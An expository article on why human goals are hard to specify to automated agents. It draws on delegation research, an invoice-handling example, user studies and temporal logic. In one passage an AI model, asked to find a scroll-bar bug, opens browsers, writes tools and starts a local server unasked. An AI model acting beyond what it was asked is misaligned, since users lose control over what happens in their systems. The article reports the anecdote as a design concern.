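# Specifying intentions to an automated agent: why human goals are hard to turn into instructions

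## What an instruction to a machine has to contain

A software agent is a program that carries out a task of several actions for a person who doesn't direct each step. Researchers have worked on such programs since the 1980s. Most current agents run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can take requests in plain English. These agents can browse the web, run code and make payments. With any agent, the person has to turn a goal into instructions the program can act on, and those instructions usually fail to capture everything the person wants.

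### Goals, plans and delegation

An example from Donald Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) shows how the main terms differ. Someone is reading as daylight fades. The reader's goal, meaning the state of affairs they want to bring about, is more light. A plan is a set of actions, usually ordered, meant to achieve a goal. Here, the reader could open the curtains, move to a brighter seat, or switch on the lamp. After choosing the lamp, the reader still has to decide how to switch it on, such as which hand to use, and then do it.

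An intention is a goal a person is committed to, together with the plan and limits they have in mind, stated or not. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) take from the philosopher Michael Bratman the contrast between intending something and merely desiring it. People weigh desires against one another, whereas an intention settles what they will do and resists reconsideration. For example, someone who is reading may want more light and also want to stay seated, but once they intend to get up and switch on the lamp, they stop weighing those desires.

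One of the options in Norman's example is to ask somebody else to flip the switch. The reader then needs a specification, which they wouldn't need to flip it themselves. A specification here means whatever the other party receives to act on: a program, rules, examples, preference data or a written request.

This is much of the difference between using a tool and delegating a task. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) studied software in which people drag and connect objects on a screen. Each operation is quick and reversible, and its effect shows at once, so someone who gets the wrong graph can erase a line and draw another without having had to foresee the mistake. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a look back at the Xerox Star office computer, Johnson and Roberts observed that such interfaces encourage people to think of the machine as a tool, while natural-language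 interfaces encourage them to think of it as an assistant, agent or coworker.

Delegation means giving another party a task and the authority to do it while staying answerable for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) requires much more of "intelligent" delegation, including clear roles and boundaries, clarity of intent and some basis for trust. Authority is probably the easiest part to write down. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, a user called Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses. Alice is the accountable owner. A computer can enforce every term of that grant, but the grant doesn't specify which trades Alice would prefer, and she presumably prefers some to others.

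### The invoice example

Suppose the owner of a small company gives an agent access to her email, her accounts and the company's bank, and writes: "Deal with the supplier invoices that arrive by email." A bookkeeper with a year in the job could act on this. An agent new to the company would have to settle at least the following:

- Which messages count. Suppliers also send quotes, statements, reminders and credit notes. Some invoices come as a link with no attachment, and some come from fraudsters.
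- The order of checking and paying. The owner expects a comparison with the order and the delivery before any money leaves the account.
- How much the agent may spend, on one invoice or in a month, before it needs her approval.
- What to do about a mismatch. If the invoice lists twelve boxes and ten arrived, the agent could pay for ten, pay for twelve and claim a refund, write to the supplier, or leave the matter to her.
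- When the job is done. It could end with the payment or with the entry in the accounts, and "arrive" could cover this morning's mail or every invoice from now on.
- What the agent must not touch, such as the rest of her mail or the bank details on file for each supplier.

The sentence is underspecified because it fits several courses of action, not all of which the owner wants. An agent that moved every invoice into a folder would have dealt with them, in a sense, and so would one that paid each invoice within a minute of its arrival.

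### Why a longer list is no cure

The owner could add a rule that the agent may pay any invoice under $500 from an approved supplier if it matches an order. But a supplier might then send the same invoice twice, and both copies would match the order. If she adds a rule against duplicates, the agent might hold back the second of two equal monthly instalments. Each new rule adds to the time she spends on delegating and contains words ("approved", "matches", "duplicate") that also need explaining.

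In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Terry Winograd, a computer scientist, and Fernando Flores gave the classic argument that this process has no end: "Our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit." In their example, one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first person looks, cannot see any and asks where it is. The other replies that it is "in the cells of the eggplant."

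If someone who wants a drink asks whether there is water in the refrigerator, answering that there is some in the eggplant is accurate but useless. Changing the question to ask for water to drink would not solve the problem in general, and neither would any other rewording. David Chapman, who discusses the exchange in Meaningness' *purpose of meaning*, describes two settings that show why. If the two people work in a biochemistry lab and need to store a chemical that traces of moisture would spoil, the questioner needs to know about the eggplant. If they are lost in a desert and find an eggplant bush growing in a broken refrigerator, the answer is useful even to someone who is thirsty. The right answer depends on why the person is asking, and Chapman argues that nobody can list all the facts that bear on that. Winograd and Flores make the same argument about the question of whether pigs can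 have wings. Anyone who asks it seriously has some purpose, and a good answer has to fit that purpose, regardless of whether genetic engineering could one day produce a pig with wings.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence who wanted to build it on formal logic, rejected the book's attack on his approach but took its examples seriously. McCarthy (1986) admitted that some of them were a problem for the formal methods of the time, and he especially liked the refrigerator question. He thought the remedy was better logic, including methods that let a system withdraw a conclusion when new facts come in, and perhaps a formal treatment of context. So the two sides disagreed about whether a machine could ever hold the necessary background. McCarthy's remedy would still not help the owner write that background into her request.

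By this argument, no list can be complete, but a partial one can still be worth writing because a $500 limit caps the loss on any one payment, however the agent interprets "supplier".

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, apply the refrigerator exchange to present-day agents. They argue that people get by with vague requests because a competent listener knows enough context to guess right, or knows to ask. If you ask a friend for coffee, you won't get a bag of raw beans, but an agent might buy a coffee plantation or order a cup for delivery in three weeks. These examples are invented, and the essay calls for a way to measure such failures, so it doesn't show how common they are. Still, the agent has to fill in whatever the list leaves out.

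### The gulf of execution

Norman uses the term "gulf of execution" for the distance between what a person wants and what a system accepts. Hutchins and colleagues describe it as lying between the user's goals "and the way they must be specified to the system". The gulf of evaluation runs in the other direction, from the machine's output to the person trying to work out whether the goal has been met.

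A bank's payment form accepts an account number, an amount and a date. A business owner filling it in is thinking something closer to "pay Harris for the paper, minus the box that got wet", so she has to look up the account and do the subtraction herself. Hutchins and colleagues ask whether people can say what they want in a given language for instructing a machine, and whether they can say it concisely. Designers can reduce the user's work by building in terms from the trade, such as an "approve invoice" command. But this makes the language less general, because it becomes hard or impossible to express tasks that don't break down into those terms, probably including the deduction for Harris's wet box.

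A language model accepts any sentence, but people still have difficulty telling it what they want. Ram and colleagues point out that older software could recognise only intentions that fitted a structure its designers had fixed in advance, whereas people can now express wishes that fit no such structure. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam and colleagues, 2023) divides the remaining difficulty into knowing what the model can do, how to tell it what one needs, and what to expect back. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still counts the distance between what users intend and the prompts they write as a core challenge. A payment form makes the owner fill in an empty field before she can continue, but a language model will accept the invoice sentence as it stands.

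### Three sources of the gap

Sometimes the owner has not decided what she wants, for example when a delivery comes up two boxes short and she has never thought about what should happen then. Ram and colleagues distinguish two kinds of undecided detail. For some details, such as whether the agent files invoices by date or by supplier, any reasonable choice would do. Others matter to her, but she will form a view only when she sees the options. When she reads a draft letter threatening to withhold payment from a supplier she has used for twenty years, she may discover that she would rather pay and telephone.

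Sometimes she has decided something but has not said it. Her rule that nothing goes out before the delivery note is in is so familiar to her that she does not think to mention it. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same thing among people at work, where an experienced person misjudges what a junior colleague knows and gives an under-specified request. Sometimes people cannot put what they know into words. Ram and colleagues cite Gensors, a system that watches for conditions its users describe. A parent may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but be unable to state the criteria. Similarly, an owner may recognise a suspicious invoice without being able to say what makes it suspicious.

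Sometimes she has said it, but in words the machine interprets differently. To her, a "supplier" is a firm that sells her stock, but in the accounts software the word may also cover the landlord, the electricity company and a freelance designer. This is the eggplant problem again, and it is the hardest of the three to notice because the instruction looks complete to her and the agent has a definite meaning to act on, so neither has a reason to stop.

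It helps to distinguish these cases because their remedies differ. If the owner forgot to mention a rule, a question from the agent will quickly bring it out. If she has no view yet, she would have to make one up to answer, and she might do better comparing two or three drafts. If the agent has confidently misread a word, it will not ask.

The evidence for these distinctions concerns the design of systems more than their users. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on interactive systems and recorded what each design assumed about the user's intent, because a paper's description of a system cannot show what its users had in mind. They covered only open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and their scheme has no separate category for misreading. They do not estimate how often each source would cause trouble in a job like the invoices.

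### Why sequences are harder than single actions

An instruction to process an invoice can go wrong in more ways than an instruction to switch on a lamp, because the order of its steps matters. If the agent pays before checking the invoice, the check can reveal a loss but not prevent it. The person giving the instruction therefore has to specify the order as well as the actions.

An instruction also needs conditions, because the agent will run into facts that the owner did not have when she wrote it. Take six yes-or-no questions about an invoice: whether the supplier is known, the amount matches the order, the goods have arrived, the total is under the limit, the bank details are unchanged and this is the first copy. They allow 2⁶, or 64, combinations. One rule, "if any answer is no, ask me", covers 63 of them, but it leaves the owner to handle every awkward case herself. An early mistake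 can also affect later steps. An agent that mistakes a reminder for a new invoice can carry out every later step correctly and still pay twice.

An instruction also has to account for side effects, the changes an action causes besides the one the person wanted. Paying a bill early may empty the account that wages come from. Opening a message marks it as read, so the owner may overlook it. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter controls on tasks that can't be undone, such as sending an external email or executing a trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting the email. An instruction to "deal with" something could include tasks of either kind.

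An agent can also reach a correct result by steps its user didn't expect. Schneier and Raghavan describe how the AI researcher Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. The model found the bug, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the fault and started a local web server, none of which he had asked for. This is a single anecdote, and they report no damage, but an agent that handled the invoices with the same freedom would be acting inside a bank account.

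A sequence also needs an end. In Cohen and Levesque's formal account, which Ram and colleagues summarise, an intention is a goal that its holder keeps until they believe it is achieved, unachievable or no longer relevant. A standing request about invoices is never achieved, because another invoice arrives next week. If the owner wants the request to lapse on a certain date or when she hires a bookkeeper, she has to say so.

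### Ways of instructing an agent

The owner has four main ways to get all this across. She can write out the steps as rules, a script or a program, such as "if a message comes from an address on this list, save the attachment and compare its total with the order." She can demonstrate by processing a few invoices while the software records what she does and generalises from it. She can let the agent learn her preferences from her choices between ways of handling an invoice, or from her ratings of what it has done. Or she can ask in ordinary language, as she did. An agent may also infer her goal and plan from her behaviour alone, which researchers call plan recognition. People mix these methods, and the owner might well ask in a sentence, set the spending limit as a rule and correct the first few payments by hand.

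## Deciding what to hand over and how much to say

The owner of the small company could pay the invoices herself. Whether an agent would save her work depends partly on how much she would have to tell it, so she has to think about that before she decides whether to delegate.

### When delegating pays

Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis (1997), in *Delegating to Software Agents*, used research on how people delegate to each other to analyze delegation to software. Someone who hands over a task has to judge whether the other party is competent, explain the job and monitor the work, and she may be anxious about losing control of it. She would have none of these burdens if she did the task alone, and a faster agent doesn't reduce them.

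Suppose an invoice takes the owner six minutes. She spends an hour explaining the job to the agent and another half hour trying it on old invoices to see whether it is any good. After that she takes two minutes to check each invoice it handles. One in twenty goes wrong and costs her twenty minutes to put right, which averages one minute per invoice. She therefore saves three minutes on each (6 − 2 − 1), and she has ninety minutes to recover, so she breaks even at the thirtieth invoice. In general, delegating pays after

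N = F / (d − c − r)

repetitions, where F is the time she spends once at the start, d the time the task takes her, c the time she needs to check it and r the average time for repairs. With forty invoices a month she is ahead before the month is out. With five a month it takes her half a year.

The time spent on each check, c, makes a large difference, and anxiety can raise it even though the formula has no term for anxiety. If the owner is nervous and spends four minutes on each check, she saves only one minute per invoice and needs ninety invoices to break even. If she reopens the order and the delivery note every time, which takes her five minutes, she saves nothing and never breaks even.

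The figures are invented, and they leave out money, which matters a good deal if the agent pays a large bill twice. They still suggest that work is worth delegating when it comes up often, she can check the result much faster than she could produce it, and mistakes are easy to undo. Work she cannot do herself is a different case, because she would otherwise have to hire somebody. Christopher Miller (2005), in *Delegation Architectures*, a paper on directing unmanned military vehicles, concedes that delegation can cause more work than it saves, as happens with a badly trained subordinate.

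More explanation should mean fewer mistakes, but it also takes time. If the owner spent another hour on instructions and that halved the agent's errors, she would save an extra half minute per invoice and recover the hour after 120 invoices.

### Goals, known plans and constraints

The management advice in Milewski and Lewis is to state goals and reasons rather than detailed steps. Reasons help the agent handle cases that the steps don't cover. Suppose the owner tells the agent to match every invoice to a delivery note, because she once paid for boxes that never came. A bill for a software subscription has no delivery note. An agent given only the step may hold the bill forever, whereas one also given the reason could check that the subscription works and then pay.

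That advice assumes a subordinate who can work out the steps. Christopher Miller wants supervisors to be able to give loose guidelines for one task and exact instructions for another, and to be more explicit wherever they doubt the subordinate's abilities. He distinguishes five ways to delegate, which a supervisor can combine, and attaches a different duty to each. The examples here apply them to the invoices.

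| What the owner gives | What the agent then has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Reach it by any available means, or report that it can't | "Have every valid invoice paid by its due date." |
| A plan | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it can't | "Match the order, match the delivery, pay, file." |
| A negative constraint | Avoid the action or state, or report that it can't | "Never change a supplier's bank details." |
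| A stipulation | Include the action or state, or report that it can't | "Pay from the trading account." |
| A policy | Aim for the most valuable result on the owner's scale | "Keeping old suppliers happy matters more than early-payment discounts." |

If the owner gives the agent only a goal, "any available means" could include borrowing from the wages account to meet a due date. If she gives it only a plan, the agent has done its duty once it has followed the steps, even if the supplier is still unpaid.

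Miller and his colleagues built some of this into a system called Playbook, named after the book of set moves that a sports team rehearses. A coach can call a play in a couple of words because the players already know what it involves. Playbook holds a similar library, a "shared task model" that both the operator and the planning software use. In a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft, the operator first chooses one of three plays, such as "Airfield Denial". The software already has the outline of such a mission, which consists of flying in, attacking and flying out, perhaps with an attack on air defences as well. The operator has to add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planner.

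An operator who wants more control can open up any part of the play. For the inbound flight, for instance, they can choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, then specify further details, down to the manoeuvres that the aircraft's own control programs carry out. They can also stop at any level and let the planner fill in the rest. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft. If the operator's choices conflict, say because the aircraft don't have enough fuel to reach the target, the planner reports the problem.

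Naming a known plan is probably the best of the five methods where it is available, since the owner says little and still knows roughly what will happen. A bookkeeper who has done the month-end payments before needs only the instruction "do the month-end payments". But somebody has to build the library of plays first, and in the prototype the operator could not add a new top-level play. A goal suits work for which no play exists, provided the agent knows how to do that kind of work. Constraints on single steps suit an owner who is sure of only a few things. She can write "never change bank details" without deciding how the agent should file the paperwork.

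A policy is for situations that the supervisor can't foresee. Miller's example is a military radio network with too little capacity, where commanders say in advance how much different requests are worth. A commander might value requests for weather information at 0.2, but at 0.8 when they come from a reconnaissance task and involve a particular satellite and division. The software applies the first statement that fits a request, so the specific statement has to come before the general one or it would never apply. Superior officers have policies too, and each can decide whether their value sets a maximum for the subordinate's value, sets a minimum for it or is averaged with it. Miller thinks more specific instructions will generally bring supervisors closer to the result they want, and he would reserve policies for the unexpected.

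*Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes instructions that are more specific than a goal but don't spell out every step. The prototype directs simulated trucks and helicopters that gather information after a hurricane. The supervisor assigns tasks and can attach three kinds of guidance to an agent's decisions. A permission requirement makes the agent get approval before certain actions, such as abandoning a survey above a given priority. A consultation requirement leaves a decision to the supervisor, such as where to put a staging base. A strategy preference steers the agent's own choices, such as by having it ask relief organisations for information before sending vehicles.

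The owner could use all three: "ask before you pay more than $500", "let me decide what to do about short deliveries" and "try email before you telephone a supplier". But Myers and Morley's agents may do anything that the supervisor has not restricted, so if the owner forgets to write a restriction, they are free to do what she meant to prevent. Myers and Morley chose this default because they wanted agents that work largely on their own. Their agents also come with plans for every task they might receive, so guidance only adjusts behaviour that is already competent. An agent without a plan for processing a credit note would need more from her than preferences.

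This work offers a vocabulary for the choices a person makes when briefing an agent, but no evidence that people do better with such interfaces. Miller describes his systems as proofs of concept, which he and his colleagues had not yet tested rigorously with users. Playbook handled only plans and stipulations, while policies ran in separate software. Myers and Morley left human-computer interaction outside the scope of their project.

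### How people brief a colleague and an AI

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what people write when they have no form to fill in. They recruited 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, all with long experience of AI tools that work for extended periods. Each participant thought of a project that would keep a new team member busy for a few months, such as a literature review, a gesture-driven musical instrument or a home renovation. They then had 20 minutes to write a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes to write one for an AI, in an order the researchers varied. The researchers told participants that the AI was competent, ran on the latest models of the time (they named Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5) and could write and run code, search the internet and produce documents. They interviewed the participants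 afterward.

The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175-word average for the briefs to a human colleague. Lengths varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 220 and 132 words respectively. Both versions usually covered the project's purpose, goals and milestones. Petridis and colleagues compare the human version to a compass because it gave a direction and left the route to the colleague, often with questions such as "would you be interested in...". They compare the AI version to railway tracks because participants tried to fix the route in advance.

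Every participant told the AI in detail what to produce, and one asked for a score from 0 to 100 for how novel his research was. Eight told it where to look for information. The man planning the renovation listed the city's building and planning departments and even social media posts. He said that for a human he would keep only the first two paragraphs of his instructions, because anyone who didn't know to visit the planning department was not worth hiring. Many participants also told the AI when to stop and report. One who wanted a literature review told it not to search until she had approved the search criteria.

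In the interviews, participants explained this by saying they expected an AI to follow the letter of an instruction and, if something was missing, to "steamroll right ahead" where a colleague would stop and ask. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Another participant's brief for the AI repeated everything in the brief for a person and added a note that set daily check-ins and gave the AI permission to explore widely. None of the participants thought they had to spell out that permission for a person.

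So these participants followed the management advice when writing for people but largely abandoned it when writing for machines. No AI or colleague carried out any of the briefs, so the study can't show that the extra 171 words prevented any mistakes. It records beliefs about models from 2025, and Petridis and colleagues expect some of the need for step-by-step instructions to fade. Having each person write both versions removed differences between writers, but it may also have led people to exaggerate the contrast, since they knew the researchers were comparing the two. The sample was also small and technical. Finding out how often language-model agents go wrong because of gaps in their instructions would require testing the agents.

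Some participants also made assumptions about cost that the owner should be wary of. One assumed that agents and their time are free, which she called her "flying car assumption", and designed a scheme in which pairs of agents competed to produce the output she would like best. Another said that a human team has to cut four projects down to one, while AIs could do all ten and let him look at the outcomes. Petridis and colleagues point out that these people work for a large technology company, where they rarely see the bill for computing. Even if the computing were free, someone would have to look at ten outcomes, so c in the invoice formula would stay the same.

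### What people leave out when they write for people

Short briefs work between colleagues because the reader fills in what they leave out. An older experiment, reported in L. A. Miller's *Natural language programming* (1981), gives some idea of how much a reader can fill in. Miller asked 14 college students with no knowledge of computers to imagine that they were file clerks in a personnel office, with three files of employee records and six requests from management. For each request, they had to write instructions for somebody else, such as a new clerk, and Miller stressed that the instructions should be detailed.

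Miller then counted the necessary actions that the students had left out. The easiest request, for a list of photographers with a "superior" rating, needed only one file, and the 14 students together omitted one action. The hardest, for technicians earning at least $6 an hour and unmarried employees earning less, meant combining all three files, and the students omitted 54 actions, or nearly four each. Many forgot the steps for getting from one file to another, which required looking up an employee number first. The request to work out everyone's wages was much simpler, but the students still omitted 17 actions, and some never mentioned multiplying hours by pay. Miller supposed that they saw the calculation as a single action that needed no explaining.

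The students also said little about what to do when a condition failed. They wrote "if" instructions, but never one with an "otherwise". Miller showed about two dozen other people a two-line extract that told the reader to see whether a person was over 50 and to write the name on a list, and asked what they would do if the person was not over 50. Nearly all replied that of course you go on to the next person. When he asked whether the instructions implied this, they typically answered that it is what one always does then. This check was informal, but it shows how readers can fill a gap in instructions without noticing it.

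References caused similar trouble, because in 42 percent of cases a reader had to look outside the current step to find out which record, list or item the writer meant. Miller also noticed that people tend to give the main action first and add the qualifications afterwards. In his invented example, instructions for packing Christmas decorations begin with how many go in a box and end with a reminder to pack only the unbroken ones. A person reads to the end before starting, but a machine that carried out each line as it came would have packed the broken ones before reaching the reminder. The owner might well write "pay the Harris invoice, then file it, and make sure the paper arrived", which also relies on the reader finishing the instructions before acting.

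Miller offers two explanations for the omissions on the hard requests. The students may have known the full procedure but expressed it badly, or they may never have worked it out. Which is right can't be determined from his data, though the students started typing almost at once and changed very little afterwards, which perhaps favours the second. The difference matters for anyone who delegates, because writing more won't help an owner who has never worked out what happens when a credit note covers half an invoice.

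### Telling apart the things left unsaid

Ram and colleagues call a missing detail underconstrained if any reasonable choice would do, underexpressed if the person has an answer in mind but hasn't conveyed it, and indeterminate if the person cares but hasn't formed a view yet. Each calls for a different response from an agent.

When a request leaves a detail open, the agent can pick a value and let the person change it. Sonora, a system that builds three-dimensional soundscapes from spoken requests, does this when someone asks for a sound without saying how loud it should be or where it should come from. Other systems turn the open details into sliders with sensible starting values. The owner's filing order is such a detail, and asking her about it would only waste her time.

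When a detail is underexpressed, she already has the answer and the agent needs to bring it out. The agent can propose its interpretation and ask her to confirm or correct it. Ram and colleagues explain that this explicit check is necessary because a wrong guess otherwise looks the same as a right one. The agent can also offer a short list of options, which is easier for her than composing an answer but fails if the right one isn't listed. Or she can point to an example, if she has one. A single question would be enough to bring out her rule that no payment goes out before the delivery note is in. Using a default would be the worst response, because the agent might pay first and she would find out from the bank statement.

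When a person has no preference yet about a detail, systems offer candidates or ask open-ended questions, and the person forms a preference while responding. The options shape what the person comes to want. If the agent shows the owner three stern letters to a late supplier, she may settle on the mildest and never consider telephoning. Ram and colleagues warn that people can come to regard a system's suggestion as their own idea, and they found that few systems record who contributed what.

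When an agent asks "What should happen with short deliveries?", the owner can state her rule if she has one, but must invent one if she hasn't. The wording doesn't show which of these the agent has assumed. She can help by telling the agent why she has left a detail open. It takes her a few seconds to write "File them however you like", "I have a rule for short deliveries, so ask me" or "I don't know yet how to handle late suppliers, so show me some options". The participants who laid railway tracks mostly tried to specify every detail in advance, which takes a lot of work for details that don't matter and is impossible for those they hadn't decided.

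Ram and colleagues derived these pairings from what designers had built, and they didn't measure whether users got better results when the response fitted the condition. The logic is still persuasive, and it exposes a weakness in most of the systems they reviewed, which rely on a single mechanism. A system built to offer candidates will keep offering them to an owner who knows exactly what she wants and only needs a chance to say it.

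## Writing out the steps: rules, scripts and programs

The most exact way to tell a machine how to do a job is to write out the procedure. A script is a short program that runs the same steps every time. For the invoices, the owner or someone she hires might write this one:

```
every weekday at 9:00
    for each unread email with a PDF attached
        if the sender is on the supplier list
          and the total matches the order
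          and a delivery note is on file
          and the total is under 500
            pay the total to the account on file
        otherwise
            forward the email to the owner
        mark the email as read
```

The first line is the trigger, which starts the work. "For each" makes the steps repeat until no unread emails are left, when the script stops for the day. The four conditions come before the payment because the order matters, and "otherwise" covers the exceptions. The students in L. A. Miller's filing experiment never wrote an "otherwise", and most programming languages don't require one. Without it, a script does nothing when a condition fails, and nobody is notified.

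The script looks careful, but three ordinary events break it:

- The owner opens an invoice on her phone at 8:55. The email is no longer unread, so the script skips it, and she learns of the problem when the supplier complains.
- A Dutch supplier bills 480 euros for an order of 480 euros. The numbers match, so the script pays 480 dollars.
- The bank makes a payment, but its confirmation never arrives and the script stops with an error before the last line. The next morning the email is still unread and still passes every test, so the script pays again.

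Programmers call such a script brittle. Each fault can be fixed, but the script contains only the steps, not their purpose, which is to pay each supplier the right amount once. It therefore can't detect that the second payment is a mistake.

### Trigger-action rules

Many people who would never write a ten-line script will write a single trigger-action rule, which has the form "if this happens, do that". Services such as IFTTT ("if this then that") let people assemble these rules from menus. IFTTT already had millions of users when Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, pointed out that such rules don't distinguish between two kinds of trigger or among three kinds of action.

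| Kind | Meaning | In a smart home | With the invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event trigger | A change at one moment | The doorbell rings | An invoice arrives |
| State trigger | A condition that lasts for a while | It is raining | The account holds under $2,000 |
| Instantaneous action | Over at once | Send an email | Notify the owner |
| Extended action | Takes time, then ends by itself | Brew coffee | Print the month's statements |
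| Sustained action | Leaves something in a new state | Turn the lights on | Block payments to a supplier |

The rule "if it is between 3 and 4 pm, turn the lights on" pairs a state trigger with a sustained action. On the reading that Huang and Cakmak treat as the logical one, the rule turns the lights on at 3:00, when the state becomes true. It has no action for 4:00, when the state ends, so the lights stay on until a person or another rule turns them off.

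Someone who said this sentence to a housemate would probably want the lights on for that hour only. That still leaves some details undecided. If somebody switches the lights off at 3:20, should they come back on? If they were already on at 2:50, should they go off at 4:00 or stay on?

Huang and Cakmak gave rules like this to 60 American crowdworkers, only one of whom had ever used IFTTT, and asked what would happen. For the 3-to-4 rule, 22 said the lights would never go off. The other 38 chose different answers; one option was that the lights would go off once the trigger was no longer true. When the trigger was "if it turns 10:00 am", 36 said the lights would stay on. The action was the same in both rules, so some people must have inferred from the trigger when it would end.

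Participants also disagreed about when an action would start. Only 4 expected an action with the 3-to-4 trigger to begin exactly at 3:00, while 46 thought it could begin at any time in the hour. For "if it is raining", only 6 chose "any time", and the rest expected the action within ten minutes. For "if it turns 10:00 am and the doorbell rings", 33 said the action would happen if the bell rang at exactly 10:00, which would almost never occur, and 19 allowed a gap of a minute or more.

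Huang and Cakmak ran a second study because building rules might teach people how the rules work. In it, 42 participants used a working interface to create rules for five described behaviours and then interpreted five more rules. One task was to keep a thermostat off as much as possible but set it to 72 degrees when the outside temperature fell below 40. Thirty-three people wrote only the rule that turns the heating on, and six wrote both that rule and the one that turns it off. Another task was to send themselves an email on days when they reached work by 9:00. Half the participants wrote "if I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which fails if they arrive early. Twelve participants built a correct rule.

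These participants were carrying out somebody else's wishes, and the wording of the tasks may have misled some of them. People also did better in an earlier study by Ur, McManus and colleagues (2014). Huang and Cakmak report that its participants could correctly build a given set of rules about 80 percent of the time, even with several triggers and actions. That study didn't separate events from states, whereas Huang and Cakmak chose tasks to bring out the difference. People probably do well with rules like "if an invoice arrives, save the attachment" and badly when a rule involves a state that lasts over time.

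### Bugs in short rules

Rules that people write for their own homes also have problems. Nandi and Ernst built a tool that works out which triggers a rule needs. They ran it on 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, a home automation platform, and found that 80 percent had too few triggers. For example, a rule that turns on a light when motion starts after dark won't turn it on for someone who was already moving when it got dark. Some of these gaps may never have bothered anyone.

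Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, sorted such faults into ten classes concerning control flow, timing and users' mistaken expectations. They showed 153 people ready-made rules, half of which had a bug, and asked them to predict what each rule would do. For most classes, a bug made the prediction harder. One likely reason is that people guess what a rule is for and assume it works, which gives the right answer only when the rule has no bug.

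One of these classes is repeated triggering, in which a rule keeps firing as long as its condition stays true. A rule that orders a pizza when its owner comes within a mile of a pizza shop may order many pizzas. In an infinite loop, one rule sets off another, which sets off the first again. In *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022) tested two remedies for such misunderstandings on 30 Italian students with no programming experience. One remedy replaced "if" with "when" for events and "while" for states. The students judged 79 percent of scenarios correctly with this wording, compared with 64 percent with "if".

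The other remedy was to explain that the system checks its rules repeatedly. This made no significant difference overall, though it seemed to help with the buggy rules. Even with both remedies, 5 of 15 students missed the fault in the buggy scenario, although the rule was short and they had been told it might not work.

Testing a rule in a real home is slow because the rule may fire only once or twice a day. To speed this up, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, used a simulated house, where 30 people spent 84 hours repairing rules that were nearly right. One set of rules kept a room bright but sometimes opened the shades while people were asleep. Participants who had only the usual rule editor often failed to fix this problem. Participants did better with tools that proposed new rules after letting them mark on a timeline when a device should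 or shouldn't have acted, or after inferring this from their manual corrections. People may be able to identify when a device did the wrong thing even if they can't say which condition is missing from the rule.

### Statements about time

A trigger-action rule covers what to do at one moment, but some of what the owner wants concerns the whole course of events. She wants no payment before delivery, and she wants no invoice to go unanswered. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for statements of this kind. According to *Tempus fugit* (2026), a paper about a game built on the logic, Pnueli introduced it for checking programs. It treats time as a sequence of steps and adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

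- G(x): x is true now and at every later step.
- F(x): x is true at least once, now or later.
- X(x): x is true at the next step.
- x U y: y becomes true at some point, and x is true at every step until then.

Two formulas express the owner's wishes for a single invoice:

**G(billed → F settled)**

Read aloud, this is "at every moment, if the bill comes in, then at that moment or a later one the agent settles it."

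**(¬paid) U delivered**

This means that the agent doesn't pay until the goods come, and also that the goods do come, which is easy to overlook. If the supplier goes bankrupt and never delivers, the formula is false, even though the agent was right to keep the money. The owner needs a weaker operator, W, which rules out payment before delivery without requiring delivery to happen.

The first formula sets no deadline, so an agent that settles the bill in forty years satisfies it. Signal temporal logic, an extension for measured quantities, adds time limits to the operators. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a paper on translating plain language into this logic, uses F with the subscript [0,30] to mean "within thirty steps". If each step is a day, the owner could use this to require the bill to be settled within thirty days.

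### How people misread the formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining LTL in a talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it. The researchers collected questions and common errors from 90 students in a logic course, then tested 57 students from the next year's course and 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before. Most of those 29 worked in formal methods, the field that uses logic to check software. A final group of 11 students explained their reasoning aloud. The questions were about simple things, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

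Reading formulas was easier than writing them. The 57 students were wrong 23 percent of the time when translating a formula into English, and the researchers 15 percent. When translating English into a formula, as someone instructing a machine has to do, the students were wrong 47 percent of the time and the researchers 28 percent. Half of the students also missed that "until" means the second thing will happen.

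The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out G. Suppose the owner wants no payment without a delivery and writes "paid → delivered". Without G, this constrains only the first moment. If the agent hasn't paid at the start, the formula is true, even if the agent later pays without a delivery. A program that checks the agent against the formula would report no fault. *Right or Wrong* (2024), an analysis of novices' answers to software modelling exercises, also found that about 15 percent of answers in temporal logic allowed too much, compared with about 7 percent in two simpler logics.

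The owner might instead check a formula that someone else has written. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well 62 adults could do this, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. Each saw 30 starting positions in a grid game of capture the flag, along with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's moves, and had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win. On average they were right 45 percent of the time. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

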